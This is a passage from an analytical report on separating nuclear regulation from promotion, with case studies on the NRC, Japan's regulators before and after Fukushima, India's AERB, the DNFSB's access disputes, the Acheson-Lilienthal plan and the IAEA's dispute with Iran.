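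The NRC received nearly 140 different comments. Supporters included Valar Atomics and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York had doubts. Opponents pointed out that some military data might be classified and that the two departments may accept different levels of risk. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that the rule does not change its safety standards. It also stated that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review."

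That assurance is easier to keep for measurements than for judgments. A test result showing how neutrons behave in Valar's core is useful whichever agency authorized the test. But a conclusion that the shielding is thick enough depends on the dose the Energy Department was willing to accept, and the department no longer requires doses to be reduced below the legal limit. The NRC would have to reassess the shielding under its own rules.

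Missing tests are harder to deal with. A company can only submit data from experiments that someone chose to run, and the Energy Department had a reason to prioritize those that could be finished by July 4. The NRC can ask for more, but it has fewer experienced staff and a fixed deadline. The Defense Department may also be a customer. AP's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026) reports that Antares expects its first reactors to go to military installations. A future buyer's approval could therefore help the company obtain its commercial license.

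Nieh has defended closer cooperation by saying that independence does not mean isolation. The NRC's own principles have included nearly the same words since 1991. There is a good argument for the idea, because ignoring another agency's measurements wastes money and may leave the regulator knowing less. In the principles, however, the sentence introduces a duty to seek facts and opinions openly from companies and the public. Sharing test results fits that duty much better than sharing unpublished rules with the companies alone.

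### What the test reactors show about safety

The pilot program could improve safety if its reactors run for long enough under realistic conditions, because a working prototype can reveal faults that calculations miss. An agency that required every safety question to be answered before allowing a small test might never get the answers that only testing can provide. Small reactors also contain less radioactive material than large ones, which limits the harm from an accident.

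Most of the tests so far have been too limited to provide this kind of evidence. When Mark-0 became critical, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely." Mark-0 had produced less than 100 watts and contained no coolant. At that power, fuel builds up so little radioactive material that it gives off almost no heat after shutdown. The test could confirm predictions about the chain reaction but not show whether the design can cool its fuel after a failure.

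Ward 250 provides better evidence. Valar built it as a complete system, with cooling and controls, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*. On July 2 it reached 100 kilowatts of heat and generated some electricity. But Valar hopes to scale the design to 5 megawatts of electricity, so even this test covered only a small part of the intended power range.

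The department's announcements of the five reactor startups mention no accidents, but an agency has little reason to report problems in press releases celebrating a success. Even a complete record would be weak evidence of safety this early. If each reactor had a 10 percent chance of a serious accident per year, an intolerably high risk, all five could run continuously for four months with about an 84 percent chance of no serious accident.

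Longer tests should be more informative. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. Aalo plans a full-power test the same year at 30 megawatts of heat, more than three million times the output of its July 4 experiment.

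## Partial separation in Japan, India and the US weapons plants

Congress gave American reactor licensing its own agency in 1974, but many governments have only partly separated nuclear regulation from promotion. Until 2012 Japan kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. India's nuclear establishment still helps choose its regulator's members. At the plants that make American nuclear weapons, the only independent federal safety body can give advice but not orders.

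### What the treaty requires

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), experts from its member states drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety between 1992 and 1994, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it took effect in October 1996. Under Article 8, states need only take "appropriate steps" toward effective separation. They must also give their regulatory bodies enough authority, expertise, money and staff.

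Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires states to separate the functions of regulation and promotion, but it does not require them to put those functions in separate agencies. The convention defines a regulatory body as any body or bodies with the legal authority to license and regulate nuclear plants, so several offices can share the work and one of them can belong to a ministry. The article does not cover who appoints or can dismiss the regulator's head, or whether staff may move between regulation and promotion. It also applies only to civil nuclear power plants, not to weapons plants or military reactors.

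A state that ignores Article 8 faces no penalty. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another at a meeting whose debates are confidential. The IAEA also runs a closer check, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, but only when a government invites it. The government first assesses itself. A team of mostly senior regulators from other countries then spends about two weeks interviewing officials and watching inspections, and compares what it finds with the IAEA's safety standards. The team makes recommendations, and a second team usually visits a few years later to check what the government did about them.

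Such a team can judge laws and staffing fairly well. It is less likely to see how officials behave when safety becomes expensive, and its members may be lenient because they want the same treatment when their own country is reviewed. In 2007, less than four years before three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, a team visiting Japan concluded that the country's safety agency was effectively independent of the office that promoted nuclear power, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

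### Japan's safety agency before Fukushima

From 2001, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, also housed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which inspected the reactors. Officials rotated among the ministry's offices, so someone who made trouble for a power company might soon have a job that depended on its cooperation. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, reviewed NISA's work and wrote guidelines, but it could not license plants or punish their owners.

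On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the plant, which stood 10 meters above the sea, and knocked out most of its emergency generators. Japan's parliament appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), the first independent commission it had chartered. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission's ten members included a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors and a local resident, and that they held 900 hours of hearings.

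The commission found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, yet gave the company no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters. It gave NISA that figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

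The rules on blackouts were also weak. Under guidelines from 1990, designers did not need to plan for a long loss of power, because the power lines or generators would soon be repaired. When the Nuclear Safety Commission reconsidered this a few years later, it asked the power companies to write the justification for keeping the rule. NISA later learned of measures that American plants had to take after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep fuel cool if they lost normal power and controls, but it did not pass them on to Japanese companies. The inquiry thought those measures might have prevented the accident.

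The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to a summary by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways. It called the relationship regulatory capture and traced it partly to the companies' greater expertise. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure came from NISA's place inside METI. The blackout rule adds to that doubt, because the body that let the companies justify it was outside METI and had no duty to promote reactors. However, that body's support staff at the time came from the government's science agency, which was developing its own reactors.

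The tsunami is better evidence against the old structure. Some delay was understandable, because TEPCO's estimate was disputed and a sea wall would have been expensive. But moving a few generators uphill or fitting watertight doors would have cost far less, and an agency could have required those measures without settling the scientific question.

### The regulator Japan created in 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies in September 2012. It is attached to the environment ministry but makes its own decisions. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The new law also let the regulator keep an old plant shut until it met new standards, a power NISA had not clearly had.

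To end the rotation of staff, the law barred NRA officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with some exceptions in the first five years. But METI officials can still move to the NRA, and in 2022 its three most senior staff posts all went to people who had begun their careers at METI or its predecessor. These appointments do not prove bias, since Japan had few other places to find experienced nuclear officials.

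The NRA has used its powers against the industry. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the world's largest nuclear plants, because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first refusal under the standards it issued in 2013. By early 2026, 15 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

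The NRA still depends on companies for data. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, and the NRA stopped its review. An outside tip had alerted the NRA. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a separate group that looked back after ten years, describes a "homework style" of regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and considers a company safe once it completes them. It contrasts this with setting an objective, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and letting the company decide how to meet it. Even a regulator free of political pressure could use the homework style and miss a hazard that its tasks didn't cover.

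The clearest sign of continued political pressure is the change to the operating limit for old reactors. The 2012 reforms limited a reactor to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA agreed. In 2022, with energy prices high, the government wanted reactors to run longer. NRA staff met METI officials at least seven times to discuss the change before the commissioners took it up in public. In February 2023 the commissioners approved a new system of safety checks for old reactors by four votes to one. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, objecting that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not improve safety. Parliament then moved the time limit into a law that METI administers, and allowed companies to exclude from the limit years when a reactor had been shut down for reasons such as a safety review.

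The NRA had said in 2020 that how long a reactor may run was a question of energy policy, not one for the NRA. That position is defensible, because inspection shows a reactor's condition better than its age does, and the NRA must still approve old reactors at least once every ten years. But the old limit had stopped reactors without anyone having to prove them unsafe. A regulator that must first find a fault is more exposed to missing data and to pressure over the cost of delay.

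### India's regulator and the 2025 law

India's government set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) by executive order in 1983. The AERB reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also heads the Department of Atomic Energy. That department designs reactors, owns the company that runs them and makes the material for India's nuclear weapons. The AERB also relied on the department's laboratories for much of its technical advice.

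An agency created by executive order can lose its powers the same way. In 2000, two years after India tested nuclear weapons, the government removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does much of the weapons work, from the AERB's oversight. The center's own safety council took over that role.

In 2012, India's national auditor found that the AERB had no power to make rules and had never written the national radiation safety policy its founding order called for. The largest fine the law allowed was 500 rupees, then about nine dollars. About 91 percent of the country's medical X-ray units were operating without AERB registration.

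These findings are clearer evidence of a weak regulator than of a conflict of interest. The Department of Atomic Energy had no obvious reason to protect unregistered X-ray machines, so shortages of staff and legal authority probably explain that result. The conflict more plausibly explains why the weakness lasted. A stronger AERB would have reduced the department's influence over its own regulator, and the department was the government's main adviser on nuclear law. A bill to replace the AERB lapsed in 2014 without a vote. In 2015, an IAEA review team recommended that India put the regulator's independence into law, and India took ten more years to give the regulator its own legal basis.

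India's Parliament passed the SHANTI Act in December 2025, when the government wanted private money for reactors. The law repealed the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and allowed private companies to build, own and operate nuclear plants, the state broadcaster News On AIR (2025) reported. Its roadmap calls for 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Central government introduces SHANTI Bill, 2025*. India had about 9 gigawatts when the law passed.

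The AERB now exists by statute, so the government can no longer abolish it with an order. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* explains that a plant needs two approvals: a license from the central government and, if the work could expose people to radiation, a safety authorization from the AERB. In principle, the AERB can therefore stop a reactor that the government has already licensed. The government keeps sole control of enrichment and the management of spent fuel.

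The appointments are harder to reconcile with independence. The government appoints the AERB's members on the advice of a search committee set up by the Atomic Energy Commission, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025*. The chairperson and the one other full-time member must be eminent in nuclear energy, and most people in India who qualify have spent their careers in the Department of Atomic Energy. Members' first terms last only three years, so anyone who hopes for another has a reason not to offend the people who choose members.

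The law may satisfy the wording of Article 8, because the AERB's functions are now legally distinct. But under the treaty, any body that grants licenses is part of the regulatory body, and in India the licensing authority is the same central government that set the 100-gigawatt goal. Private ownership could help enforcement, since the AERB may find it easier to fine private companies than the state-owned plants it has dealt with so far.

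### How the US weapons plants escaped outside scrutiny

The Department of Energy owns the American weapons plants and hires companies to run them. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) directs weapons production. The department also writes the safety rules, approves each plant's safety analysis and penalizes contractors that break the rules. A set of department slides, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), quotes a statute that describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator."

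During the Cold War, the US government kept independent overseers away from its nuclear weapons plants to make as many weapons as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). Much of what the public learned about the plants came from outsiders. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver shaped plutonium into pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. After a large fire in 1969, scientists from outside the plant tested the soil nearby and found plutonium, much of which had leaked from waste drums stored in the open. In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to ten of them in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, but no Energy Department official faced charges.

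Hanford, in Washington State, produced much of the plutonium for US weapons. In 1986 public pressure led the department to release about 19,000 pages of records, which showed that the plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s. One release, in 1949, was deliberate, and nobody had told the people living downwind. Hanford also has 177 underground tanks of radioactive waste, more than a third of which have leaked or probably have.

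Secrecy does not explain all of this. Engineers in the 1940s also knew less about radiation, and the plants were operating in what the government regarded as an emergency. But the tanks kept leaking and the drums kept rusting long after the emergency had passed, and the department's own inspectors had the security clearances needed to examine them.

### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. It has five seats for civilian experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board's staff study designs, visit plants and report what they find. The Board can require reports from the Department of Energy and send the secretary formal recommendations. The secretary may reject a recommendation but must respond publicly.

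The Board's advice can be enough to get a test done. In 2010 it recommended large-scale tests of the equipment meant to mix waste at Hanford's planned treatment plant, because poor mixing could let plutonium settle or flammable gas build up. The department agreed to run them.

In 2019 the Board recommended better protection for workers near the tritium plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, in case of an earthquake followed by a fire. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then required it to report yearly on improvements there, which at least kept the issue under discussion until the department missed the April 2026 deadline.

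Fires at Los Alamos show the limits of a board that can only advise. The laboratory's workers handle plutonium in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. In June 2026 one caught fire, the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023 by the Board's count. Most of the glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). The Board could warn the department and Congress, but it couldn't close the unprotected boxes as a regulator could have.

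Congress had a serious reason to limit the Board's power. Los Alamos is the only American site now able to make pits, so a board that could close it could halt weapons production. The 1988 law leaves that decision to a secretary who answers to the president. Because the Board can only advise, this arrangement depends on its having the same information as the secretary's own staff.

### The disputes over access

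The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary may refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their job. In 2018 the department issued an order that let it decide what the Board needed. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2020 by narrowing the secretary's power to refuse and confirming that the Board may see internal drafts. Congress later told the two agencies to write down how they would cooperate, and they signed an agreement in 2022.

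The dispute returned four years later. In July 2025 the DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the previous six months. On March 10, 2026, two senior department officials sent a memo to the managers of the department's sites. It described the Board as an advisory agency, prohibited giving it draft standards, and told managers to withhold anything they thought might be outside its authority until headquarters had decided. In July the DNFSB (2026) told Congress of eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. It also listed requests that the department had not answered.

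| What the Board asked for | Why it wanted it | Position at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles weapons | To judge whether the exemptions are sound | Refused, as "intended strictly for internal purposes" |
| Documents on electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex | Stray current could reach an explosive device | NNSA stopped cooperating in March while it considered whether the subject was the Board's business |
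| Schedules of underground plutonium experiments in Nevada | To plan oversight of hazardous work | Refused |
| Draft changes to the rule on workers' radiation doses | To comment before the rule changes | No answer, six months after the due date |

The memo's argument is strongest for facilities unrelated to nuclear weapons, because the Board has no authority over them and some of the reports it wanted covered both kinds of facility. But the law lets the Board decide what information it needs, and an official who blacks out the material on other facilities has to guess what might matter. The memo's position on draft standards contradicts amendments Congress had already passed. The memo also cites a clause that excludes weapon safety from the Board's functions, but omits the next sentence, which gives the Board any weapons information it needs for its other work. The DNFSB (2026) made these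 points to Energy Secretary Wright in April and asked for an answer by the end of May, but had received none by July.

The refusals are more worrying because they came while the department was increasing production and rewriting its safety rules, including by dropping the ALARA principle on radiation doses. The Los Alamos Study Group (2026), which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, reports that NNSA said in January it had already raised the limit on workers' doses there above 1 rem a year. The Board asked for Wright's memo on ALARA and had not received it six months later. There is no proof that anyone withheld these papers to hide a hazard, but the Board is now less likely to find a hazard if one exists. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November 2026.

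### One member out of five

The Board has also lost most of its members. It needs three to act formally, and fell below that number in October 2023 and again in early 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Patricia Lee has been the only member since Thomas Summers left at the end of his term in October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) points out that the defense act that strengthened the Board's right of access also barred members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms expire. Congress therefore protected the Board from the department but made it more dependent on the president, who nominates replacements.

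After a year without three members, the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations, according to Spokane's Spokesman-Review. This matters because the secretary, though free to reject a formal recommendation, had to answer it in public, and can ignore an informal one. Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the power to demand reports from the department. Some department officials have since argued that they need not respond while the Board lacks a quorum. The Board replies that the law sets no such condition.

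The White House did not cause every vacancy on the Board. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) notes that the Board has not had all five members since before the Covid pandemic. The Board has not always worked well with more members, either. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says earlier reviews blamed quarrels among the members for much of a past decline in the Board's effectiveness.

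### What each arrangement could stop

The NRA has stopped a reactor at Tsuruga, which an advisory board could not have done. Before 2011, however, Japan had a bigger problem than a lack of legal power. NISA knew about the flooding risk for about five years and did not press TEPCO to deal with it. A body like the DNFSB might have done more good there than its weak powers suggest. With a right to see TEPCO's files, it could have found the 15.7-meter estimate in 2008 and published it, and the company and the ministry would then have had to explain why the generators were still in the basement.

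An advisory board is a poor substitute for a regulator when the danger is already publicly known. Nobody disputes that the glove boxes at Los Alamos need fire suppression, so another report about them adds little. Someone independent has to be able to close them, but everyone who now has that power works for the Department of Energy or its contractor, or is a politician who wants the plutonium pits produced.

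India's AERB has had the power to stop reactors for decades, but it could use that power only where the government let it. Its new statute makes the power harder to take away, though Japan's experience suggests that a statute is limited protection when a government badly wants electricity. In 2023 Japan's parliament moved one decision to another ministry, so it did not have to overrule the NRA on any particular reactor. The NRA had already agreed, by four votes to one, to rules that allowed for the change.

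## Promotion and inspection in one international agency

Reformers in the United States, Japan and India tried, with mixed success, to put some distance between the people who develop nuclear technology and the people who check it. In March 1946, five consultants to the US State Department had recommended giving both jobs to one body. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would mine the world's uranium, run its most dangerous nuclear plants, and look for anyone doing the same in secret.

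Their work is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. Lilienthal was then running the Tennessee Valley Authority and became chairman of the AEC within a year.

### The case against a body that only inspects

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard. The basic difficulty was that the same mines, reactors and enrichment plants can serve both power stations and bombs. If countries may run them for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to work out what the operator intends to do with the product.

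Barnard and colleagues also doubted that inspectors would know enough. A plant using a new enrichment method might look nothing like existing ones, so inspectors who had never heard of the method would not know what to look for. Inspectors would have to do research to keep up, but Barnard and colleagues thought that able scientists would not want a job that consisted mostly of auditing accounts and looking for signs of bad faith. A single enrichment plant might also need 300 inspectors, all foreigners with special privileges, who would question staff of every rank.

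Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium. It would run all the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under license, such as running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would mix with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb.

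Under Authority ownership, only the Authority could legally mine uranium, so an inspector would have to prove only that someone else had opened a mine, whatever its purpose. The Authority could also avoid ore deposits and processes that were hard to audit. Its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give technical advice, and the consultants expected them to learn more that way than by formal inspection.

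The consultants openly gave the Authority a "dual purpose," promoting atomic energy and keeping it secure. In terms of the multitask model, they were counting on the two tasks to help each other, and Biber expects little neglect when tasks do. That is plausible for knowledge, since people who design enrichment plants are good at recognizing them, but less plausible when a safeguard reduces output. An Authority that supplied much of the world's nuclear electricity would have had the same reasons as the AEC to keep a doubtful plant running.

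### Why the plan failed

Nobody outside the Authority would have inspected its own plants. The consultants suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, could oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. This might have been a weak check, judging by the Joint Committee, which oversaw the AEC but promoted nuclear power as eagerly as the AEC did.

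A country could also seize the plants on its territory. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no seizure would leave the others at a disadvantage. But this would put plants for making bomb material in some countries that might never have built their own.

Critics also questioned denaturing. Within weeks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered its scientists to review the idea, according to the US State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They concluded that denaturing would help but was not enough alone. Denaturing has not worked well for plutonium. The international inspectorate now treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

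The transition was the hardest part of the plan to win support for. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, and it would have released American knowledge in stages. Other countries would have had to admit the Authority's geologists and give up control of their uranium while the United States still had the only atomic weapons.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations, adding punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. Neither government would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The plan failed because of the rivalry it was supposed to remove, so the idea that developers make better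 inspectors was never tested.

### The agency that followed

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, four years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It has both of the Authority's purposes but not its monopoly. Proposals for an international artificial intelligence agency are usually modeled on it.

Article II of the IAEA Statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able," that its help does not serve any military purpose. Article III allows the agency to encourage research, supply materials and train scientists. It also allows the agency to apply safeguards to projects it supports, or to other activities if the countries concerned ask.

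Under the safeguards in Article XII, the agency can examine the design of a plant, require records and send inspectors, who have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board tells the country to correct the violation and informs the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's aid and demand the return of materials.

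That last penalty made more sense when inspection was mostly a condition of aid. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, whether or not they receive aid.

The agency must both promote nuclear technology and inspect its use, and the Statute does not rank the two duties. Its regulatory powers are unusually weak, though. It cannot license or close a reactor, so its duty to promote cannot lead it to approve a dangerous plant. The conflict would instead affect how thoroughly inspectors look and how plainly the agency reports what they find.

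### What keeps the two jobs apart

The agency has one department for safeguards and another for technical cooperation, its aid program. Both report to the director general, and the Board supervises both. This resembles the AEC's structure after 1961, when separate staffs answered to the same five commissioners.

Safeguards and technical cooperation are also funded differently. All members must help pay for safeguards, in proportions based on their shares of the United Nations budget. Technical cooperation depends on voluntary contributions, a quarter of which came from the United States between 2004 and 2012 (Getmansky, *Who Gets What from IOs*). An inspector's salary therefore doesn't depend on how much aid the agency delivers. But safeguards also get extra money from individual countries, such as the US support described in *Building an Effective Nonproliferation Program* (Stern and Pepper,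 2013).

Article VII bars the director general and staff from seeking or taking instructions from any government and from disclosing confidential information. Member states promise not to influence them. A government still has some say in who inspects it, because the agency must consult it before assigning inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several of the most experienced inspectors.

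The Board offers much less protection. Its 35 members are governments, and the Statute does not require them to set aside their own interests. The Statute reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so those with the largest nuclear industries are nearly always on the Board. A simple majority decides most questions, including whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The Board also chooses the director general for a four-year term, with the approval of a conference of all members.

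### Aid as a bargaining chip

Developing countries tend to see technical cooperation as development aid that the agency owes them, while richer countries see it more as something given in exchange for others accepting inspection. Getmansky used aid records to test whether politics affected which countries received aid. Countries whose policies differed from those of the United States were more likely to get aid, and in some cases got more of it, when they sat on the Board or accepted tougher inspections. Neither factor had this effect for countries whose policies were closer to those of the United States.

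The link between aid and tougher inspections is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the promotional program can encourage members to cooperate with the protective one. The link between aid and Board seats suggests that aid may also buy votes, or that members use their seats to get projects approved. Getmansky could not see which applications the agency had refused, so some of the pattern may reflect who applied.

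The bargain can also work against safety. In 2006 the agency refused to help Iran with the safety of a research reactor because of concerns that the help could assist a weapons program. This may have been the right decision, but it meant accepting a less safe reactor.

Some critics think the inspection side has become too dominant. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* argues that governments concerned mainly with proliferation have reduced the agency to a "nuclear watchdog," and warns that some developing countries have distanced themselves from it. Roberts, writing for an American nonproliferation group, worries instead that conflicting goals inside the agency sometimes delay new inspection tools.

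### Did the aid help anyone build a bomb?

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined whether the agency's promotional work had undermined its protective work. Earlier studies had covered nuclear aid from one government to another but not technical cooperation, the most widely available kind. Brown and Kaplow compared data on the agency's aid with data on which countries had pursued nuclear weapons. Countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to have weapons programs.

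This does not establish that the aid caused the programs. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, and would appear in the data as a recipient with a weapons program even if the help made no difference. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it, because governments hide such intentions. Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can also strongly affect the result.

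The sums are also small, averaging about $400,000 per country per year between 2004 and 2012 by Getmansky's estimate, and much of the program concerns medicine, farming and water. That money would cover little of the cost of an enrichment plant, although a few well-trained engineers may be worth more to a weapons program than their training cost.

Others doubt that civil nuclear aid leads to weapons at all. Hymans (2011) argues that it can hold back a developing country's weapons capacity, partly because scientists with foreign contacts find it easier to emigrate. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that proliferation is rare in large part because governments feared such programs would lead to weapons and intervened to prevent it. On that account, safeguards and outside pressure may help make the aid safe, so the rarity of proliferation is not a reason to promote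 nuclear power without them.

### What Iraq had hidden

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, agency teams working alongside United Nations arms inspectors discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had not entered. Iraq's main method relied on huge electromagnets, an approach the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. American specialists who knew the old equipment helped identify it in photographs, which lends some support to the 1946 argument about knowledge.

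The inspectors' limited task was probably a bigger problem than lack of knowledge. Their job was to check the material that Iraq had declared, which they did, and in practice they did not search for anything else.

Governments had written those limits around 1970. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets. Negotiators therefore confined routine inspections mostly to agreed points where material could be measured. Member states' commercial interests weakened the inspection standard in this case, and the agency's own promotional staff seem to have played little part.

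The discovery led the Board to confirm in 1992 that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The Board also asked governments to submit designs as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began using satellite images and intelligence from governments, and inspectors began wiping surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium that could reveal undeclared work.

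An early test came in 1993, when the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea, relying on its own samples and American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so they can look for undeclared activity. Joining is voluntary, and 126 countries had joined by June 2016, Getmansky reports. These changes made it harder to hide a program like Iraq's. But they also made inspectors more dependent on intelligence from a few powerful governments, which decide what to share and may have their own reasons for wanting a site searched.

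### The states that inspectors mostly leave alone

The NPT recognizes the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-armed and does not require them to accept any safeguards. Each has made what the agency calls a voluntary offer, a list of civil plants that inspectors may visit. The agency usually chooses only a few to inspect, because its money is limited and the visits reveal little about weapons. Each government can take plants off its list, which has never included its military program.

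The United States first offered to accept inspection of its civilian nuclear plants in 1967, mainly because countries without nuclear weapons had complained that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against American ones. Such offers spread some of the burden of inspection to countries with nuclear weapons and let inspectors practice at advanced plants, but they were never meant to check weapons programs.

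India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept inspection only at particular sites. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in 2009. Even a country without nuclear weapons can remove material from normal safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an exception that Australia plans to use.

The five countries that have exempted their own weapons also sit on the Board and vote on whether others have broken the rules, which makes charges of partiality easy to bring. Barnard and colleagues described a version of this problem in 1946, when they wrote that other nations had to rely on America's peaceful intentions or build atomic programs of their own. Inspecting everyone else can still be useful, since fewer nuclear-armed states are probably safer than more.

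### The dispute over Iran

Iran has made such charges repeatedly since 2025. As an NPT member without nuclear weapons, it must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. On June 12, 2025, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Later that month the United States bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

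Just before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the agency's yardstick for highly enriched uranium, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Iran would probably have had to enrich this uranium further to make a practical weapon.

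Inspectors have not been able to check what happened to the stockpile. In June 2026 the Board demanded information about it and access to the sites, and Iran rejected the demand, according to *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. In September the Board again found Iran non-compliant and referred it to the Security Council. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to *Iran Accuses IAEA of Political Bias* (Rahman, 2026), a commentary critical of the decision. Iran replied that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuing aggression, Press TV reported.

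When the Board met again in November, the director general, Rafael Grossi, said the Bushehr power plant was the only declared site inspectors had been able to visit, according to a Persian-language article on HeadTopics. He added that until inspectors could see Iran's declared material, the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of it. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an article from the Iranian news agency ABNA24, quotes a joint statement in which the United States, Britain, France and Germany said Grossi saw no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

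Iran's complaint about Grossi's findings is the weakest of its charges. Its mission in Vienna accuses him of double standards for worrying about uranium while keeping silent about the bombing. But it also points out that his reports have never documented the diversion of a single gram, according to ABNA24's Bosnian service, so Iran is relying on the reports of the man it criticizes. Those reports cannot show what happened after June 2025, because nobody has been able to check. Grossi's November statement did not accuse Iran of diversion. In June 2025 he said publicly that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, which he would have had little reason to say if he were trying to justify an attack.

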